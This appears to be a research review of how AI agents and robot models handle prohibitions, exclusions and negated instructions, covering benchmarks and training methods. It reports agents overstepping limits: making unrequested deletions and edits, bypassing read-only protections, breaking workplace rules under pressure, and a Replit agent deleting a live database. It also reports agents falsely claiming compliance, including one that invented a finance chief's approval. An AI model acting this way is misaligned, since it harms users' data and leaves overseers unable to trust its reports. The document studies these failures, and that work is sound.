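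A program checked each step and told the model about any violation. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correcting 65.4% of its violations, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%. With reasoning on, Opus completed 34.2% of the tasks, including those where it corrected violations, but only 14.8% without any violation. The test software ignored calls above the cap, but in real use an agent may not be able to take back an extra email or payment.

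### Changes that nobody requested

Users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone. Someone who asks for a new function expects, without saying so, that the rest of the program will stay the same. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tests such unstated limits with about 7,400 tasks based on real software projects. For most measures, a program compares the files before and after the agent's work.

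In the code-writing tasks, agents had to fill in a missing function from a written description in the file. In the file tasks, they had to delete a file or move a function to another file. The table shows how often agents changed something they should have left alone.

| Agent software and model | Code tasks: changed the description | Code tasks: changed other code | File tasks: deleted other files | File tasks: edited other files |
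|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 50.5% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| smolagents, Qwen-Coder-30B | 22.0% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 2.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.3% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2% | 6.3% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder-30B | 26.7% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 21.5% |

The highest rates are for rewriting the description, which does not change how the program runs. Unrequested deletions, which are much more serious, were common in the file tasks but occurred in at most 0.5% of the code-writing tasks. Agents seem to delete too much mainly when the task already involves deleting or moving things. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on the code-writing tasks, changing the description in 2.2% of cases and other code in 0.2%. All of these models are at least a generation old.

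Agents that use websites make similar mistakes. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 tasks on seven imitation websites. In one task, the agent had to mark five unread invoice emails as read. It failed if it missed any of them or marked any other message. The researchers checked the website's stored data and ignored what the agent said it had done.

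The researchers ran each task on a normal website and on a version made harder by, for example, misleading records, delays or false confirmations. They sorted the failures on the harder sites for six agents that read web pages as text. In 18% of these failures, or roughly one in ten of all runs on the harder sites, the agent made every requested change but still failed, usually because it also altered something it should have left alone. The share of failures ranged from 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate is probably lower on ordinary websites, which contain fewer traps. Agents more often failed by stopping before they had made all the requested changes.

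Agents sometimes make unwanted changes when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one off partway and had a language model continue it as the user. In one version, this simulated user asked only questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, Kimi edited three files when asked to explain a design choice. Some of the other edits affected only comments or notes, and a human reviewer did not regard these as violations.

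### Stating what the agent may touch

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether agents stay within limits more reliably when the user states them explicitly. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

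The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, which differed only in whether the request included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent took an unauthorised action.

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
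| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Removing the paragraph led GLM-4.6 to take unauthorised actions in 13 scenarios where it had previously taken none. The true effect may be smaller, because Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand, and a repeat of the MiniMax test without the statement gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the style of the request, the files and other details, the clarity of the permitted scope changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

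The software around the model made a larger difference. Across the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which the researchers had set to run without permission checks, compared with 1.1% in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. The automatic scoring was somewhat too strict. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those scored as violations were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

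Lim and Neo found that an explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. In another version of their test, an agent needed to change a file marked read-only. The three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they treated the error message as a fault to repair. After the researchers added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. In one of those sessions, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it.

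### Forgetting a rule or overriding it

In that session, Kimi K3 broke the rule because it prioritized finishing the task, not because it had forgotten the rule. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated workplaces, where agents that broke a rule had nearly always seen it first.

Pressure to finish made violations more common. In half of the runs with a rule, Lee and colleagues told the agent to finish the task and sent up to six automatic messages if it stopped early.

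| Where the rule appeared | Violation rate without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Half of the additional violations occurred before any automatic message arrived, so an opening instruction to finish the job was often enough to cause a violation. A model judged a sample of the violations under pressure and classified 83% of the agents as using the user's goal to justify them. Agents most often broke the prohibition by using an emergency option meant for other situations.

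In one task, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that still lacked a second signature. Whether it obeyed the rule against paying without that signature depended on where the rule appeared. When the rule was only in a document, the agent stopped twice, then released the payment after the second automatic message. When the user stated the same rule, the agent refused to pay through all six messages.

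Gamage's test and this one both included the larger Gemma 4 31B. In Gamage's test, it followed all eight formatting rules almost perfectly for 25 turns. In Lee and colleagues' test, it broke rules from workplace documents in 66.0% of tasks, even without added pressure. The model could write Gamage's report without bullet points, but obeying the rule in Lee and colleagues' tasks meant leaving the work unfinished. A model that remembers rules well in a long conversation may therefore still break a rule that blocks its task.

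Agents also differed greatly. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models in a single agent program and no commercial models. None of the models had special training for long autonomous work, and such training might make the problem worse. The researchers cite an August 2026 OpenAI report in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve and increasingly turned to methods outside their permitted limits.

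Users cannot rely on the agent to admit a violation. In 60 of the 178 final reports that the judging model examined, the agent falsely claimed to have followed the rule. In another 49, it described the action without mentioning that the action broke a rule. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory filing. It added a note that the finance chief had approved the filing by email, submitted the filing, and reported the invented approval as fact.

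### A deleted database

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. It is unclear from the outcome alone whether the agent lost track of the freeze or overrode it. Repeating the instruction might have helped in the first case, but removing the agent's permission to delete the live database would have prevented the deletion in both.

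## What do robots do when told to leave something alone?

Robots trained only on positive instructions usually fail when a request contains an exclusion, even one as simple as "the drink that is not red". *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot model that completed 92.8% of its positive instructions but only 2.6% of those with an exclusion. A few hours of further training raised its success with exclusions to about 88%, but the test covered only exclusions the model had been trained on.

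### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, most of which are built on a vision-language model. That model represents both words and patches of the camera image as tokens, and its layers pass information between the text and image tokens.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of turning the result into movement. Some models produce movements as tokens, like text. Others, such as π0 (pi-zero), have a separate network that generates them as continuous numbers. Li and colleagues did most of their work with π0.5, a later version of π0.

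In the simulation, each command to a two-armed robot consists of 14 numbers, seven for each arm (six joints and a gripper). The model receives three camera images, the position of the arms and the instruction, and produces a short series of commands. The robot carries out up to 32 of them before the model receives new images.

Robot models learn from demonstrations, each a recorded movement paired with an instruction. Training adjusts the model until it reproduces the movement when given the same instruction and similar images.

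### Why "except the knife" has so little effect

The instructions that accompany demonstrations almost never include prohibitions. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) searched the 49,433 instructions in a collection of grasping demonstrations and found negation cues in 23. Most of these concerned outcomes, such as not spilling, and only five forbade touching part of an object.

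In such data, naming a part nearly always means that the robot should grasp it. Kim and colleagues suspect that models learn this, so that "do not touch the body" gives the robot one more place to grasp. They did not test this explanation separately, but another experiment is consistent with it. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) added the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before empty and meaningless instructions. All six robot models moved every time, as they had without the sentence. In five of the six, the sentence changed which task the robot carried out. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but their models had also never seen a demonstration of holding still.

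Some robot models make little use of language. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them, because it could usually infer the task from the scene. The wording matters more when a scene allows several tasks. When Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction with one for a different task in the same scene, two models completed the new task in 92% and 96% of attempts. These models respond to the actions and objects an instruction names, but that is not enough to follow an instruction to leave something alone.

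Part of the problem may come from the vision-language models that robots are built on. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a test for models such as CLIP, which compare images and captions by their embeddings. In one task, the model had to choose the correct caption from four. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named what was missing, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. CLIP gave "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same embedding, so it often chose a caption that wrongly described something in the picture as missing.

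Li and colleagues consider this weakness a key source of the robots' errors, but the evidence is indirect. NegBench did not test the text-generating vision-language models that robots such as π0 use. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations when 20 vision-language models answered negated questions about images, but Fang and colleagues report that PaliGemma, the model underlying π0, showed considerable understanding in a simple question-and-answer check before robot training. After that training, adding a negated mention of an irrelevant object cut π0's success rate from 46.5% to 22.2%, although the task stayed the same. Robot training may therefore have weakened an ability the original model had.

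### NegaBench

Li and colleagues built a simulated test called NegaBench, with two scenarios for each of five kinds of exclusion. The robot succeeds only if it completes the task and respects the exclusion, so a robot that does nothing fails. The robot attempts each instruction 100 times, in scenes that a scripted controller has already shown to be solvable.

The table shows results for π0.5. The last column gives its success after NegaAlign, the additional training that Li and colleagues developed.

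| Exclusion | Example | Positive instructions | Negated instructions | Negated, after NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | 91.6% | 3.5% | 77.5% |
| Attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | 88.0% | 0.5% | 94.5% |
| Comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 89.0% | 7.0% | 78.0% |
| Destination | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | 96.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
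| Several at once | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 99.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| Average | | 92.8% | 2.6% | 88.5% |

A robot choosing at random between a red and a green drink would pick the green one about half the time. π0.5's score of 0.5% on attribute tasks suggests that naming the red drink makes π0.5 more likely to pick it. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues do not report how many failures involved the excluded item and how many were unfinished tasks. The pattern also does not hold for every model. The older π0 succeeded in 44.0% of the attribute tasks and 15.4% of all negated tasks, while a third model, GR00T, succeeded in 1.1% of all negated tasks.

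### How NegaAlign works

NegaAlign needs no demonstrations of negated instructions. It starts with a model that has learned the positive tasks, freezes all its parameters and adds a few small layers.

1. **Linking instructions.** The researchers write a negated instruction and link it to existing positive ones. "Place any food except the chips on the plate" has two allowed versions, "Place the fries on the plate" and "Place the hamburger on the plate", and one excluded version, "Place the chips on the plate".
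2. **Using the same image.** The program takes a moment from a demonstration of an allowed task, such as placing the fries. It then runs the model on that image with the negated, allowed and excluded instructions. Any difference between the results must come from the wording.
3. **Detecting the negation.** The new layers compute a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and a proposed change to the vectors of the instruction's words. Training pushes the gate towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for positive ones.
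4. **Finding the relevant parts of the image.** The program compares the original model's image tokens under the allowed and excluded instructions. The tokens that differ most usually belong to the objects in question, here the fries and the chips.
5. **Aligning the image.** Training adjusts the new layers until those image tokens look the same under the negated instruction as under the allowed one. The unchanged movement network then receives roughly what it would have received for "Place the fries on the plate".

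The gate determines how much of the proposed change takes effect:

new word vector = old word vector + gate × proposed change

For a positive instruction, the gate should be close to 0, so the robot behaves almost as before. After training, the robot no longer needs the paired instructions. On a physical robot, the extra layers increased the time for each prediction only slightly, from 482 to 494 milliseconds.

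### Negated demonstrations and positive rewriting

The most obvious alternative is to show the robot how to carry out negated instructions. Li and colleagues trained another copy of π0.5 on 1,560 positive and 800 negated demonstrations. They also tried having a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, look at the scene and rewrite each instruction in positive terms for the original π0.5.

| Method with π0.5 | Positive instructions | Negated instructions | Training time |
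|---|---|---|---|
| Positive demonstrations only | 92.8% | 2.6% | Not reported |
| Rewriting by a small model | 71.6% | 55.7% | No further training |
| NegaAlign | 92.5% | 88.45% | 4.6 hours |
| Positive and negated demonstrations | 91.4% | 88.60% | 179.9 hours |

NegaAlign nearly matched training on negated demonstrations in this case, but it fell further behind with the other two models, reaching 57.8% against 68.9% with GR00T and 63.3% against 71.3% with π0. The training times also exaggerate the saving, because NegaAlign started from a model already trained on the positive tasks, while the joint training covered both positive and negated tasks. Avoiding 800 additional demonstrations is probably the greater advantage.

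The rewriting model often lost the exclusion. It turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate", and it returned one of the dumbbell instructions unchanged. After rewriting, the robot succeeded in 94.0% of attempts on instructions involving attributes but only 25.5% on those involving comparisons. The model also rewrote positive instructions that needed no change, which explains why success on those fell by 21 percentage points.

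A stronger model that intervened less often would probably do better. In *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra supervised a robot model and reworded its instruction only if the robot stalled or went for the wrong object. If that failed, GPT-6 Astra could briefly control the arm. Success rose from 57.5% to 70.5% across 200 simulated scenes, and the robot still succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes it had solved alone. These scenes did not test negation. Even clear positive instructions sometimes failed. When asked for a suitable tool to peel a cucumber, the robot reached into the right drawer but failed to grasp the peeler. GPT-6 Astra then told it to place "the green-handled peeler" on the board, and the robot delivered a knife.

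### Which parts of NegaAlign matter?

Li and colleagues removed or moved parts of NegaAlign to see what each contributed.

| Version | Positive instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, middle layers | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Without image alignment | 91.3% | 21.4% |
| With ordinary layers that have no gate | 40.5% | 86.7% |
| New layers placed early in the model | 92.3% | 85.1% |
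| New layers placed late in the model | 91.9% | 62.2% |

Changing how the words were represented helped little unless the image tokens also changed. Without the gate, the new layers also altered positive instructions, and the robot failed most of them.

To find out why the image matters so much, the researchers compared the movements the model produced for allowed and excluded instructions. When they stopped image tokens from attending to the words, the movements became almost identical. Stopping the movement network from attending directly to the words made little difference in the deeper layers. Therefore, in these tasks, the instruction affects movement mainly by changing how the model represents the scene.

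*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that the direct route can matter more in other situations. When an object was not in its usual place, π0.5 attended to the object but reached for where it had been during training. NegaAlign may therefore be less reliable when objects are in unfamiliar positions, a case Li and colleagues did not test separately.

### Trials with a physical robot

Li and colleagues also adapted π0.5 for a real robot arm, using 500 positive demonstrations of household tasks. They tested five negated instructions 50 times each, before and after NegaAlign.

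| Instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them" | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| "Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks" | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| "Clear the table and put everything into the cabinet except the diamond" | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| "Put a bowl into the microwave, except the stainless-steel bowl" | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
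| "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife" | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Total | 31 of 250 | 222 of 250 |

Success on positive instructions hardly changed, going from 229 to 227 of 250. When asked for the knife, the adapted robot still handed it over in 21 of 25 attempts, so NegaAlign had not simply taught it to avoid knives.

The knife was also the exclusion the robot handled worst, failing 13 of 50 times. It succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts when asked directly for the spoon, so difficulty picking up the spoon probably does not explain most of the failures. Li and colleagues do not report how often the robot offered the knife.

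The robot received every instruction before it started, but a prohibition that arrives midway raises other problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that some models trained not to perform a task still completed it if they took over partway through, while others dropped the bottle they were holding.

### Exclusions the robot has never met

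Li and colleagues tested the models on the same negated instructions they had used to adapt them, both the 13 in NegaBench and the five in the physical trials. The tests varied the positions of the objects but kept the same exclusions. The researchers aimed to adapt robots to a given set of instructions, and the results show that this works.

A model could achieve these scores by learning a separate translation for each instruction, such as from "the drink that is not red" to "the drink that is green". The test does not show what the robot would do if the other drink were blue, or if the user excluded the green one. The model that learned from negated demonstrations was also trained on all 13 instructions, while the rewriting model was trained on none of them. The rewriting model's disadvantage might disappear with new exclusions.

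The ability may not transfer. Jang and colleagues trained a robot model to hold still when an instruction was empty or meaningless. It then completed no tasks when given such instructions, but it moved every time someone asked for an object that was not there, and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of those attempts. The model had learned to recognise certain kinds of text but had not learned to judge whether it had a task it could carry out.

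Kim and colleagues' system needs no training on exclusions. It chooses how a simulated hand should grasp an object when the user forbids touching part of it, as in "grasp the handle but avoid the body". A language model identifies the part to grasp and the part to avoid, and another program locates the forbidden part on a 3D model of the object. The system then develops 16 possible grasps at once, steering them away from the forbidden part and discarding some that are heading towards it. It checks the finished grasps geometrically before choosing one.

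On 2,793 instructions with objects absent from the training data, the hand touched the forbidden part in 17.2% of cases. DextER, an existing model given the full instruction, touched it in 57.9%. Much of the improvement came from the simpler steps. Splitting the instruction and choosing the best of 16 grasps lowered DextER's rate to 29.9%, and doing the same with the researchers' grasp generator gave a rate of 19.6%. The steering accounts for the remaining 2.4 percentage points, about as much as the rate varied between identical runs.

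Only 38.7% of the grasps were both stable and clear of the forbidden part, so avoiding that part did not guarantee a good grasp. The system also needs a 3D model of the object, and when a user forbids several parts, it avoids only the first.

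## Which training methods improve the handling of negation?

Training can make a model much better at answering negated questions. In a 2026 experiment, Gemma 3 12B changed 46.9% of its answers when questions were negated. After training with a method called ALiT, it changed 85.0%, on benchmarks that were not used in the training. The evidence from whole agent tasks is more limited. Two studies trained small agents to obey rules while using tools, and both found large gains, but the tasks were either artificial or so hard that the agents seldom completed them.

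### Four ways to train on a negated question

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Yoon and colleagues compared four kinds of loss on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the table, P is the probability that the model gives a particular answer to the negated question, and Paris is an acceptable replacement for Madrid.

| Method | Loss | What reduces it |
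|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −log P(Paris) | Making Paris more likely |
| Unlikelihood training | −log(1 − P(Madrid)) | Making Madrid less likely |
| Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | −log sigmoid(0.1 × (change in log P(Paris) − change in log P(Madrid))) | Raising Paris relative to Madrid |
| ALiT | Distance from an amplified version of the model's own response | Responding more strongly to "not" |

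Fine-tuning and DPO need a replacement answer, which the researchers took at random from another question of the same type, such as one about the capital of France. Unlikelihood training and ALiT don't need one. All four methods also penalised the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions, so that it would still answer that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, such as Madrid, but doesn't specify which answer should become more likely. DPO has a similar weakness because its loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer, such as Paris, changes relative to that of the rejected one. If training makes Madrid a million times less likely and Paris a thousand times less likely, the loss still falls, and the model may end up favoring something that is not a city.

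### How ALiT sets its target

ALiT stands for Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. The diagnosis behind it is that "not" usually shifts the logits in the right direction, but too weakly to displace a confident answer. ALiT therefore trains the model to make the same shift more strongly. For every token in the vocabulary:

target logit = original logit + β × (negated logit − original logit)

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question, and a larger β amplifies the effect of the negation. To choose β, a program measures the gap m between the two highest logits for the original question. It then takes the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other token's logit exceeds that of the original answer by at least m times a factor α.

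Here is an illustration with invented logits:

| | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10 | 6 |
| Negated question | 8 | 7 |
| Change caused by "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Target with β = 2 | 6 | 8 |

The original gap is 4. The negation cuts Madrid's lead to 1, but the model still answers Madrid. For any β, the target gives Paris a lead of:

(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 3β − 4

If α is one half, Paris must lead by 2, which requires a β of 2. Considering only these two answers, softmax gives Paris a probability of 27% before training and 88% in the target.

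In general, β must be at least (1 + α) × m ÷ d, where d is how far the negation shifts the gap, here 3. A model twice as confident in Madrid therefore needs twice the amplification for the same shift. In the actual experiment, α was 1, so Paris would have to lead by the full 4 and β would have to be about 2.7.

The researchers capped β at 20. If "not" had shifted the gap by only 0.3, the formula would require a β of about 27. With the cap, Paris would still be ahead in the target, but by 2 instead of 4. If the negation had no effect or favoured Madrid, amplifying it would not help, so the program would leave β at 1 and ALiT would make no correction.

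The program calculates all targets from the untrained model and converts them into probabilities. Training brings the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer closer to these targets. Like NegaAlign for robots, ALiT builds on what the model already does and needs no examples of correct responses to negated requests. Building on existing behaviour probably also helps the model give answers of the right kind, since its response to "not" already favours other cities over dishes or rivers.

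### Why changing the answer is not enough

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, a factual question set. The table shows the results on the five other benchmarks. The fourth column is the product of the two before it. It is the share of negated questions where the answer both changed and was of the right kind, counting only questions whose original version the model had answered correctly. Diversity is 100% minus the share taken by the most common answer of each kind.

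| Method | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Changed and of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 85.7% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 51.6% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52.2% | 83.7% |

DPO has the best answer change rate, but almost half of its new answers were of the wrong kind. The rate doesn't account for this, so a model that answered "banana" to every question about a capital would get a perfect score. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) warns of a similar flaw in an older test, where a model could avoid all errors by answering negated questions at random.

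Supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher than ALiT on the combined measure, but it kept reusing a few answers. On new PopQA questions its diversity was only 8.0%, so a single answer made up about 92% of the replies of a given kind. This may be because the random replacements teach the model which answers are cities but not which city suits a particular question, so it can default to one city.

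A model that favours one reply to negated questions will answer wrongly when the user has excluded that reply. When the model's most common reply to negated questions was also the original answer, fine-tuning reduced the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. When the two differed, fine-tuning raised the rate from 53.2% to 94.8% and ALiT raised it to 67.1%. Both ALiT figures are lower than its overall rate of 85.0%, so the averages can't cover the same questions with the same weights. The breakdown is therefore better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size.

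Training with ALiT lowered the average score on four general tests only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. One of the four, IFEval, measures whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The IFEval score rose only from 80.2% to 80.4%, so there is no sign that practice with negated questions makes a model better at following instructions in general. The researchers trained only one model with ALiT and did not test it as an agent.

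### Avoiding a topic named in the prompt

Earlier, in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model to avoid any topic its prompt prohibited and discuss a stated alternative instead. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities should not recommend American ones.

To create training data for Direct Principle Feedback, a language model wrote conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentioned a forbidden topic, then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the topic. The method uses the rewritten reply as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Earlier methods had a person or a model rank several separate replies, which may differ in many ways unrelated to the prohibition.

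The researchers produced 162,000 conversations and excluded from the training data any pair of topics used for testing. The table shows how often replies mentioned the forbidden topic, with and without an instruction to avoid it.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
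| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction did not reduce how often the larger OpenHermes model mentioned prohibited topics. After training, it cut mentions by more than half, while the rate without an instruction stayed the same. The model had therefore learned to respond to the prohibition instead of avoiding those topics altogether.

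The main score counts only mentions of the topic, so a useless reply that avoids it counts as a success. The answer change rate has the same weakness. Castricato and colleagues read some of the replies and found them coherent, and the larger model's score on a general conversation test fell only from 6.28 to 6.09 out of 10. They did not test prohibitions on two topics at once or on a whole category, and the models wrote replies without using tools.

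### Extra practice with negated sentences

Developers can also train a model further on negation before training it for a particular task. Rezaei and Blanco did this in February 2025 with BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models. They created two training exercises from millions of pairs of neighbouring sentences in Wikipedia.

In the first exercise, the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. In the second, it judges whether one sentence follows another. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" can be followed by "It didn't display any images" but not by "It displayed some images". A program created the wrong continuations by adding or removing a negation.

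The second exercise usually helped more. It raised the smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.3% on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations. The share of questions the model answered correctly for every edited version of a passage rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. This stricter score matters because some edits reverse the right answer, so a model that ignores the negation will get some versions wrong.

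*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* applied the first exercise to newer models in 2026, with over 200 negation cues. On CondaQA, the best version of Llama 3.2 3B improved only from 58.9% to 59.6%, which could be due to chance. On a version of NevIR that scored each query separately, its score rose from 47.8% to about 51%, hardly better than guessing. But on a test of logical inference with negations, it rose from 53.4% to 64.4%.

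The larger RoBERTa model appeared to improve much more on CondaQA, from 54.1% to 68.0%, but little of that gain is clearly due to negation. A comparison model whose extra training used only sentences without negations reached 63.9%. In Rezaei and Blanco's experiments, the larger RoBERTa model had scored 64.9% with no extra training.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning has the model make several attempts, scores each one and makes the better attempts more likely. Unlike the methods described above, it doesn't need example answers, target probabilities or specially prepared text. It suits many prohibitions because a program can easily check whether a reply contains a forbidden word.

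Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with up to six such constraints each. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same request. They also trained the same starting model with DPO, using the same prompts and checks. The GRPO model scored 89.7% on IFEval and the DPO model 79.7%. On IFBench, a set of constraints that neither model had been trained on, the scores were much closer, at 30.6% and 29.3%.

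Training on a wider range of constraints raised the same model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general reply quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When one prompt combined a question about a flower shop's profits with a list of words to include, the trained model filled its reply with those words instead of solving the problem. Adding a second reward for overall quality brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6%, but lowered IFEval to 86.1% and IFBench to 30%.

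These scores group constraints by type, such as counting or formatting, so they don't separate prohibitions from requirements. Many constraints are also too vague for a simple program to check. *VerIF* (2025) checks length, format and keywords with code and uses a language model to check requirements such as style. *RECAST* (2025) also gives each constraint its own check. Both methods train models to write replies, not to carry out tasks with tools.

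### Penalising forbidden actions in agent tasks

An agent can exploit a prohibition even more easily than a list of required words, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this the inaction trap. When Li and Shi trained agents with penalties alone, the success rate fell to zero in every run. Their method therefore combines a reward for completing the task with a penalty for each forbidden action.

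The penalty also helps when the agent never completes the task. Suppose it fails in all four attempts and each scores 0. Every score equals the average, so GRPO produces no training signal. If one attempt instead scores −1 for deleting a database, the average falls to −0.25. That attempt is now 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it, so training discourages the deletion. This example is simplified; the actual method scores the penalty separately and attaches it to the forbidden action.

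Li and Shi first used artificial administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for success broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the penalties rarely broke one, and their success rate stayed high. The full method also rewarded agents for taking the correct alternative action and showed them a few examples of it. Without these two additions, the results were unreliable.

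The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a working computer system. The penalties applied to destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory or a database.

| | Reward for success only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Useful actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

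The agent did more useful work with the penalties, so the drop in violations was not due to inaction. The difference in completed tasks was within the normal variation between runs. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the test provides little evidence about agents that could finish a task by breaking a rule. Lee and colleagues' agents often broke rules in that situation.

The researchers also wrote the rules by hand and applied them to every task. This suits a fixed rule, such as a ban on deleting databases, but a request like "delete everything except the invoices" would need its own check. Li works for Pine AI, which makes agents for phone calls, and the paper does not test the method on real calls.

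Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, gave each task its own rules. In one task, the agent had to fetch a list, send even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and combine the results. Using the wrong tool broke a rule. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent followed:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

This score made up half of the reward for training another version of Qwen3 4B. Correct answers and similarity to a model solution made up the other half. On 360 test tasks, average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. The agent's tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 per task. On two types of procedure not included in its training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%.

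These results show that training can improve rule-following over a whole task, but they are weaker evidence that it helps agents obey prohibitions. Rules about the order and number of calls accounted for about 73% of the weight, so compliance could rise sharply even if the agent used forbidden tools as often as before. The rewards for correct answers and for matching the model solution may also have produced part of the gain. The tools only did arithmetic, and the agent still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches.

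Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and train a small helper model, such as StateForge's tracker, to keep a record of what the user currently wants.

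## Which wordings and checks prevent errors while an agent is working?

The wording of a rule can determine whether a model follows it, but the best wording differs between models. In a November 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed a coding rule in 72% of sessions when it was worded as a direct instruction, but in only 17% when it was worded as a prohibition. Software outside the model can block some errors regardless of how the user words the request, if someone has correctly translated the request into a rule the software can apply.

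### Saying what to do instead of what not to do

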